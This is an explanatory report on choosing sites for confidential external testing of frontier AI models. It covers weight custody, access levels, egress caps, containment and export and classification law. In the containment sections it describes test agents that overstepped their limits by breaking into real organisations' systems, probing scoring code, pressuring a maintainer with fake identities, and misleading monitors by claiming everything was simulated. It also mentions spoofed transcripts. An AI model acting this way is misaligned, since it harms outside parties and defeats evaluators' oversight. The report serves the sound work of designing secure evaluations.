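# Where to run sensitive tests of frontier AI models when developer and evaluator distrust each other

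## The question and the possible sites

Companies that build the most capable AI models let outside bodies test some of them for dangerous abilities, often before release. Each test has to bring together a model and a set of questions or tasks, which usually have different owners. For example, a government institute may have written secret questions about biological weapons to find out whether a company's unreleased model could help someone build one. The institute won't send its questions to the company, because they hint at what a weapon-maker would need to know and because the company could train its model to look harmless on those questions. The company won't send its model to the institute, because a leaked copy would give away its most valuable asset. Both refusals are reasonable, but the test can't be run unless one side gives way or they find another arrangement.

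In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rehearsed a solution to almost this problem. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the software for the trial, argues in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that until August 2026 every outside evaluation had left one side exposed, because either the company sent out its model or the evaluator sent in its questions.

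### What each side is protecting

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the leading commercial models at tens of millions of dollars each, and note that governments and companies now also treat the theft of weights as a matter of national security. Some developers publish their weights, which avoids the deadlock because the evaluator can download the file and test it in private. The deadlock arises with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply.

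An evaluation gives the model work to do and scores the result. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, lists several kinds. In question sets, a second model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and must, for instance, find a hidden piece of data in a target computer. Experts also probe models by hand, and "uplift" studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These differences affect the choice of site because a question set is a file that two parties can agree in advance on a program to run, while it is much harder to fit an expert who changes approach after every answer into a sealed procedure.

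The evaluators include both specialist organisations and governments. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, names METR, which measures how much substantial work an AI can carry out; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend; and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. It also reports that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which improves the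 tests but would make a leak more harmful.

Evaluators also have reasons for secrecy, which Bucknall and colleagues think the field has neglected. Test questions that end up in training data no longer measure anything. Test methods can leak too. They compare this risk to the Volkswagen case, in which cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed the engine's behaviour to match. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

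Bucknall and colleagues also call this deadlock a mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem exists when one party needs something for the evaluation that the other wants to keep private, and it is mutual when this holds in both directions. In the biological-weapons case, the developer doesn't really need to read the questions. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and protecting whatever it learns. Watching the evaluator work is the easy way to get that assurance, but it exposes the questions. A site could therefore break the deadlock by providing the assurance another way. The goal is mutual privacy, where the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test material.

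### How deep the evaluator gets to look

How much a test exposes depends heavily on how much of the model the evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels.

At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. This access can include the model's written reasoning and versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The institute could run its biology questions at this level by putting them to a version that does not refuse and having experts grade the answers.

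AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. An evaluator might fine-tune a model on biology material to see whether it shows an ability that prompting failed to bring out. This gives a more reliable upper bound on what a determined user could get the model to do.

White-box access (AL3) gives evaluators the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes as it processes a text, and the training signals that show how each part of the model affects its output. A typical test at this level trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to check whether the model is deliberately underperforming, which the outputs alone might never reveal.

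The levels cover documents and time as well as the model. AL3 includes full internal reports and more than 20 business days of testing, and even AL1 involves at least 20. Actual access has been much more limited. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

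AL3 does not require the developer to hand over the weights. An API can serve activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers, as Charnock and colleagues point out, or the evaluator can travel to the model. However, Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but count full access to the weights themselves as part of AL3. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement for "white-box access" and mean different things. One might expect a developer's machine to answer queries about the model's internals, while the other might expect the evaluator to read the weights file. Even if the file stays with the developer, an evaluator with enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. The RUSI paper includes a matrix of such risks by type of access.

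### Four meanings of "where"

The location of a test involves at least four facts: where the weights are held, where the evaluator works, whose hardware runs the test, and whose law governs it. People blur these when they say a test takes place "at the lab" or "in London." The distinction seems pedantic when an evaluator visits a developer's office and uses the developer's own machines, because the four then more or less coincide.

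Remote testing through the developer's API, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as common practice, keeps the model and the evaluators in separate places. Suppose an institute in London tests the model of a San Francisco company whose servers are in a rented data centre in Iowa. The weights stay in Iowa and the evaluators stay in London, but every question has to be sent to Iowa, where the company could read it and keep a copy. The company may promise not to, but it is unclear how the evaluator would check. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

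The question of whose hardware is used can be divided further, because a model and its commands may run on different machines. In an agent task, the model may output a command, such as one to scan a network, that some computer has to carry out. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that with Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, the process running the evaluation handles the command, and the work usually happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment set up for the purpose. In the example, that process runs in London, so the model computes in Iowa while its commands take effect on machines the institute controls, and securing one site does not secure the other.

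The company answers to American authorities and the institute to British ones. The data centre's owner may have legal obligations of its own, and the contract between the parties imposes further obligations. Moving the evaluator to San Francisco would change some of these legal arrangements but would not move the weights.

### The candidate sites

The default site is the developer's premises. The evaluator uses machines the developer controls, either in person or remotely, and the model weights stay there. The disadvantage is that the developer can watch the evaluator work, and existing arrangements with laboratories differ mainly in how they limit this.

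When testing takes place in a government facility, the developer sends its model to where the test questions are held. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, already does a low-stakes version of this. It tests models volunteered by developers on unseen data in a closed-off government testbed, beginning with image analysis. For more sensitive tests, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, but this permission is not evidence that any company has moved its weights into one.

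A neutral third country could host the test for two parties who trust it more than they trust each other. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, a role a state could fill, that sees the whole process and tells each side only what that side should know. They expect political resistance because developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy. There is some demand for alternatives to testing by companies or the US government. According to CEPA, a policy institute, when Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. CEPA adds that governments elsewhere don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

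The remaining candidate is the secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. Enclaves allow for a digital clean room, a controlled space that only approved results can leave. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of the technology, describes a version in which the auditor supplies the test, the laboratory supplies the weights, both get cryptographic proof of what ran, and the auditor receives only the results of the agreed computation.

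An enclave still runs on chips that somebody owns, in a country with courts and police. The enclave in the 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud. In the pilot of August 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, tested a Gemini model from Google with confidential questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the model's developer was also the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues hold that this need not matter, because their design does not require anyone to trust the cloud provider, and either party or an outsider could act as host. If they are right, the choice of site matters much less. Whether they are right depends on how well the chips resist an owner with physical access to them. Until that is settled, a proposal to test in an enclave also needs to specify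 who owns the hardware and which country it is in.

### What to judge a site by

Four criteria cover most of what the parties disagree about. One is weight custody, which is physical and legal control of the machines that hold a copy of the weights. It includes who could reach those machines in person as well as who has the password.

Evaluator independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose its tests, keep them secret and report what it finds. It is weak at present because outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty could favour evaluators too heavily and put model security at risk. Independence can also limit what evaluators find. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more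 about their approach.

Jurisdiction concerns which state's courts and agencies can demand the weights, seize the machines, or forbid the test or publication of its results. The state can differ for the model, the evaluator and the questions, so the four meanings of "where" need separate answers.

Containment means keeping the model under test from acting on systems outside the test. Parties negotiating over secrets can easily overlook it, because the threat comes from the model and doesn't depend on either party cheating. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that in July 2026, agents under test in the institute's own research environment took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The agents had used open internet access that the institute gave them deliberately, and had not broken out of a sandbox. The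 institute wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. A test site with no outside connection would have kept the agents from reaching anyone, but would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

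## Listing what a test exposes

Sites differ in which secrets they protect, so choosing one starts with a list of what the planned test would expose. Suppose the government institute with the secret biology questions also wants the activations behind the model's answers, so that a probe can check whether the model is withholding answers it could give. The company would expose its weights, the code that runs them, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The institute would expose its questions, its marking scheme and its probe. The results could reveal secrets of both, and if the model has tools, it could harm people not involved in the test.

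### Needs and secrets as overlapping sets

Bucknall and colleagues define the mutual privacy problem using four sets of information. P(M) is what the model's owner, M, wants to keep from the evaluator, E, and P(E) is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner. R(E) is what the evaluator requires from the owner to carry out the test, and R(M) is what the owner requires from the evaluator to allow it. The problem is mutual when P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M) are both non-empty, meaning that each side requires information the other wants to keep private.

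Besides facts, "information" here includes files such as weights and datasets, knowledge of how the other side works, and assurances, such as that a secret has stayed secret. In the biology test, P(M) ∩ R(E) contains the activations and the version of the model without refusals. The other overlap contains whatever the company would see, including the questions, if it watched the institute's staff to check that they kept to the agreed limits.

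Writing out the sets helps because some overlaps are easy to remove. The institute needs to know that the model it tests is the one the company will release, since a company could submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one. The company may not want to describe its versions, because that could reveal design details. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an arbitrary label would identify each version without revealing anything about it. The model's probabilities for each possible next word are nearly as easy to deal with. They let an evaluator get a reliable score from fewer runs, but they can also leak the width of the model's internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could plausibly cover that risk. Overlaps involving activations and training data are much harder to resolve.

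One objection to keeping the evaluator's side secret is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, but answer that secrecy can be partial. An accreditation body could assess evaluators, and evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive fields. Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help an evaluator who showed them the methods, as Anthropic said after METR's early audit. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can provide most of that help without seeing the methods, by giving the evaluator more access and information. They think the added independence may well justify the effort the evaluator might waste rediscovering what the developer already knew. This reply is weaker when time is short, because an evaluator with a week, which is about what outsiders had with Claude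 Sonnet 4.5, doesn't have time to rediscover much.

### What the developer exposes

For the developer's side of the list, a planner can start from the access–risk matrix that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026. They developed it through three online workshops in late 2025, and their paper draws on 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies. Google, one of those companies, supported the project.

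The matrix pairs kinds of access with kinds of harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are the ratings for the four kinds of access that matter most to the choice of site:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Access to computing infrastructure |
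|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | low | medium | n/a | low |
| Manipulation of the model | n/a | n/a | high | medium |
| Bypassing of safeguards | high | medium | high | low |
| Use for real-world harm | medium | medium | high | medium |
| Accidental exposure | low | high | medium | medium |
| Stolen credentials | medium | medium | medium | high |
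| Access that outlasts the test | medium | n/a | high | high |

Read access has a high theft rating in the matrix because it can include the weights file itself. An API that serves only activations should be safer, but the matrix doesn't rate it separately. Hurel and colleagues judge write access the riskiest overall because an intruder could alter the model that every later user gets. Among other controls, they recommend confining fine-tuning to a sandbox. The main worry with infrastructure access is that a thief could steal the login or the developer could forget to cancel it. Hurel and colleagues consider this kind of access the hardest to detect and revoke.

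They call the ratings indicative rather than conclusive. Some of the threats are theoretical, and companies disclose few incidents that could confirm or correct the ratings. They considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, so a government institute would have to adapt the matrix.

Two omissions matter more for choosing a site. The matrix has no column for the risk that a developer reads the evaluator's questions, and the paper concentrates on harm that people cause, leaving out most of what a model might do by itself. Some of the recommended controls, such as logging sessions and having the developer review query patterns, protect the model but expose more of the test to the developer.

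A planner should also list inference code, the software that loads the weights and produces answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) treats it as needing protection alongside the weights because it can contain trade secrets. Developers have improved recent models partly through more elaborate ways of generating answers, so a competitor could learn from the code without getting the weights. The model's architecture is valuable for similar reasons. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, to which new architectures contribute, halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. In the 2024 enclave trial, the evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights. That did no harm because the model, GPT-2, was already public, but it would matter for an unreleased model.

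### How much data has to leave

Because a model's weights are so large, a site can help protect them with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave. Suppose the company's model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so the file is 1 TB, and the site sets an egress limit of 1 GB for the whole test. The institute's test produces ten million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token.

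| What would leave | Size per token | Size for the whole test | Compared with the 1 GB cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 4 bytes | 40 MB | 4% |
| One probe score per token | 2 bytes | 20 MB | 2% |
| Probabilities for 100,000 possible next tokens | 200 kB | 2 TB | 2,000 times |
| Activations from one layer | 33 kB | 330 GB | 330 times |
| Activations from all layers | 3.3 MB | 33 TB | 33,000 times |

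The text fits easily within the cap, while a thief who used the entire allowance would get a thousandth of the weights. Compressing the weights to half their size wouldn't help the thief much. But the full activations take up 33 times as much space as the weights, and about 300 tokens' worth would fill the cap. A cap that stops weight theft therefore also blocks raw activations, so white-box analysis has to happen inside the site. The institute would bring in its probe, run it there and leave with the scores, which take up less space than the text. This protects the weights but puts the institute's probe at risk, because it would be on a machine that the company may control.

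The cap has to apply to the running total, because a daily cap of 100 GB would let the whole weights file out in ten days. Even a strict total protects only large secrets. A thousand test questions at 2 kB each come to 2 MB, so someone could smuggle out the complete set 500 times under the same 1 GB cap. A description of the architecture would fit in an email. A competitor could also train an imitation of the model on its text answers (distillation), which is why Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from ordinary queries as medium. For these smaller secrets, a person or a program has to check what the data contains before it leaves.

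### The risk a developer already runs

A developer deciding whether to allow a test should ask how much risk it adds, since weights are never perfectly safe even on the developer's own servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels that can be used to compare sites. Each level is defined by the attackers that the defences should stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of the most capable cyber powers, and level 5 those powers' top-priority operations. If a company protects its weights at level 3, sending them to another level 3 site doesn't weaken the defences around either copy, but it does add a second copy to protect and a second set of insiders who could steal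 the weights.

A developer can lose secrets without any outside test. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom the US Department of Justice indicted in 2025 for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The secrets allegedly concerned the hardware and software behind the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Insiders remain a risk even when a company insists that tests run on its own premises.

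Contractors also talk to models and rate them on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where its classifiers for biological-weapons content did not run from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there, and outside vendors vetted them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few carefully vetted evaluators would add little to exposure on that scale. The comparison is rough, though, because evaluators try to draw out the most dangerous answers a model can give.

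People can also gain unauthorised access to a model through its evaluators. SiliconANGLE (2026) described unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reportedly with the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor. The users got access to the model rather than its weights. A planner should list such access separately from weight theft, since a model that is too dangerous to release can do harm without being copied.

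Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. A developer can reasonably ask for at least the same protections at any outside site that would hold a copy of its weights.

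### What the evaluator exposes

Test questions leak into training data even when nobody means to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaked questions inflate scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. Questions sent through a developer's API could accidentally end up in later training data, even if a contract forbids it. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what those customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option.

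Even a small leak about methods can spoil a result. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a test that measures a classifier by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. If the classifier is a filter for dangerous requests and the company knows the measure, it can set the filter to block almost everything. The filter would then score close to 100% but be useless to customers. The institute should therefore list both its questions and its scoring rules as secrets.

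In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) describes this as an attempt to get the solutions to the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. METR investigated on site at OpenAI and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Whichever motive is right, a sealed test room would not be enough if the answers or the scoring code were also on an outside server. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so an evaluator can't assume that test logs are accurate.

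Results need protection after the test ends. METR (2026) sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity, with outputs from private models in the third and information about architectures, training and release dates in the fourth. In May 2026, attackers were probing METR's public systems while a bug left a database of unpublished results open to outsiders. Someone had mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models in the database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. Two months earlier, attackers had stolen a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its ordinary evaluations also use models heavily.

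The developer may also have a say in what the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to the company's comments. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms let the company protect its secrets while readers can still tell when something important is missing. An evaluator should agree on publication terms before the test, because the choice of site won't give it the right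 to publish.

### What the model can reach

Finally, a test can expose the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were working in or with test environments run by Irregular, the outside evaluator. Their task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude obtained a real company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had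 not noticed anything.

US Rep. Casar's office, which had been questioning Anthropic, asked whether the company could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. All four took place in tests built by the same partner. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

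Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that the systems it reached were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on what Claude wrote. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. Anthropic still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A planner choosing a site can't retrain the model, so isolation is the part to get right. Reviewing the model's reasoning afterwards is a poor substitute. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitors on the incidents, they missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because they accepted its reasoning that everything was simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught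 such behaviour reliably.

That month, tests went wrong in UK AISI's own environment, where it had deliberately left internet access open. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 runs, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. Faults in the test also contributed, because some prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits.

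A fault at one evaluator can affect several developers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the outside firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with conditions it published in August. These apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

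- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only connection out is to the model's API, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
- Every prompt sets out the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, while "You do not have internet access" is not, because it may turn out to be false.
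- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

A 1 GB egress limit keeps the weights in, but a single message or small file far below that limit can still cause harm outside the site. Containment depends on where traffic can go, so the site has to control destinations as well as volume.

The conditions also affect what the evaluator can keep secret. An evaluator can show that a sandbox is sealed without revealing any questions. But if a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its declared scope, which is hard unless the company knows that scope. R(M) would then include the test's targets and permitted actions, which the institute may have considered part of its secret methods.

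## Checking which laws apply at each site

Once a planner knows what a test would expose, the next step is to rule out the sites where the law forbids that exposure. It is better to do this before negotiating over hardware, because the developer and evaluator can't waive an export licence requirement by agreement.

Suppose the British government institute wants to test the San Francisco company's unreleased model with its secret biology questions. The law could restrict three kinds of transfer. The company might need permission to send its weights to London. If the institute's staff fly to San Francisco instead, the company might need permission to show them certain material there. The institute might also not be free to share its questions outside government. A site is lawful only if the parties can avoid or license every such transfer the test involves. Even then, an authority could later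 demand whatever is on the machines.

### Sending American weights abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export rules for most civilian technology. In January 2025, it added a separate entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, to its control list. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It excluded open-weight models and, according to another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models weaker than the best open ones.

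Exporters of covered weights needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the bureau would normally approve licences for a list of allies and refuse them for other countries. The United Kingdom was on the list and Singapore was not, so the biology test could probably have moved to London but not to Singapore.

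Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement did not repeal it, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

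Commerce removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026 through an interim rule that took effect immediately. In the text of that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that it never enforced the earlier control. A company that sent covered weights abroad without a licence in early 2026 probably faces little risk of a penalty, although the five-year limitation period hasn't run out.

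No US export control currently names model weights, but companies still can't send them anywhere they like. Weights might count as technology required to make something already on the control list, and separate rules bar exports to certain recipients and for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction. US rules don't treat sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end, no third party has the keys, and the storage is not in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. This exclusion doesn't mention computing, so it is unclear whether it covers weights that a chip decrypts inside a secure enclave in another country.

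The November rule also affects the hardware at a foreign site. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to American companies, or to companies with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports. Google could use this exemption to equip its own data centre in Singapore, but the Singaporean government could not use it to build its own test cluster.

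Another part of the rule could apply to a neutral host that tests Chinese models on American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licence threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than one evaluation needs. But the bureau adds up the computing power across linked data centres, so a host that already rents many chips to Chinese customers should check its total.

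### When remote access counts as an export

An evaluator in London used to be able to query weights stored in Iowa without triggering the export rules. In opinions going back to 2009, the bureau held that foreigners who use software on an American server are not receiving an export, provided they can't download the software and don't receive code or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes this as the bureau's historical position, which the November rule narrows but does not entirely overturn.

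Commerce had already departed from it on 12 June 2026, in a letter to Anthropic about its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

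A report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards prompted the export controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about items that could reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign person. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

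On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Because the requirement is gone, the court may never rule on that argument.

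Those 18 days matter more to an evaluator than the outcome. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* cites an Axios report at the time that the order blocked foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. A British institute halfway through a remote test would have lost its access, and an American nonprofit would have had to take its foreign staff off the work.

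Mayer Brown reads the letter narrowly, as showing that Commerce was concerned only with models that have strong offensive cyber abilities. Those are the models that most need testing, so this reading does little to reassure evaluators. Remote access is probably still lawful without a licence in most cases, but Commerce can end it suddenly with one letter. A contract for remote testing should therefore specify what happens to the questions and results if the government stops the test.

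### Foreign evaluators on American soil

Bringing the evaluators to San Francisco keeps the weights in the country, but it can still involve an export. Under American rules, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if the person only reads the material on a screen. The Commerce Department's rules determine that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of employer. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign.

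The model's answers can cause the same problem as its documentation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that a biological or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it, even if the model itself is not controlled. The rules exclude published information, so a model that repeats a textbook releases nothing controlled. But the biology test checks whether the model can give unpublished, practical detail on producing a dangerous pathogen, and that detail might be controlled. The evaluators could therefore read the answer before discovering that they needed a licence.

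Nationality matters a lot because licence exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application concerns one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the decision comes, and a test lasting a few weeks could easily be over by then. Some answers might also fall under the State Department's stricter rules for military technology, under which the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security expects companies to respond by keeping some staff out of weapons-related tests without cutting off their access to models generally.

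Companies in other industries use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. These plans cover matters such as physical security, training and staff screening. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt them and vet employees more closely the more access they have. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who run biological or cyber evaluations would also need a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw model weights would need even more scrutiny.

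Just Security recommends that companies log a model's inputs and outputs, because the model can produce controlled information on demand. In an outside test, this would conflict with mutual privacy because the log would contain the institute's questions. The company and the institute could give the log to a cleared third party, or encrypt it so that the company can open it only with the institute's agreement or under a legal order.

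### Questions that cannot leave government hands

Planners should find out early whether the institute's "sensitive" test questions are classified. If they are, the law restricts who may see them and where. If the institute keeps them secret only because leaked questions would make the test unreliable, it can decide for itself whether to share them.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 governs most classification. It covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, on subjects that include weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who reads classified information needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. To hold it, a company also needs a clearance for its premises, and the government checks whether foreign owners could influence the company. Evaluators therefore cannot send classified questions to an ordinary commercial data centre,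 however good its encryption. The developer has to send the model to an approved facility or run one itself.

The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately. For example, a set of biology questions could all come from published papers but together show which steps in making a weapon the government considers hardest. An institute that shares a few sample questions to reassure a developer should therefore have an official review them as a set.

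Nuclear questions are harder to handle because, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The government has interpreted this to include ideas that private people work out for themselves. In 1979, it took *The Progressive* magazine to court over an article about the hydrogen bomb that the writer had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the courts never settled how far the law reaches.

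Testing a model on nuclear weapons could therefore produce Restricted Data even if every question is unclassified, because the model's answers might contain it. A nonprofit whose experts write their own weapon-design questions faces the same uncertainty. American officials can share Restricted Data with a foreign government only under a formal agreement, such as the 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain. That agreement wouldn't let a British institute pass the material on to an AI company. The only safe assumption is that nuclear weapons tests of a model need a cleared government site.

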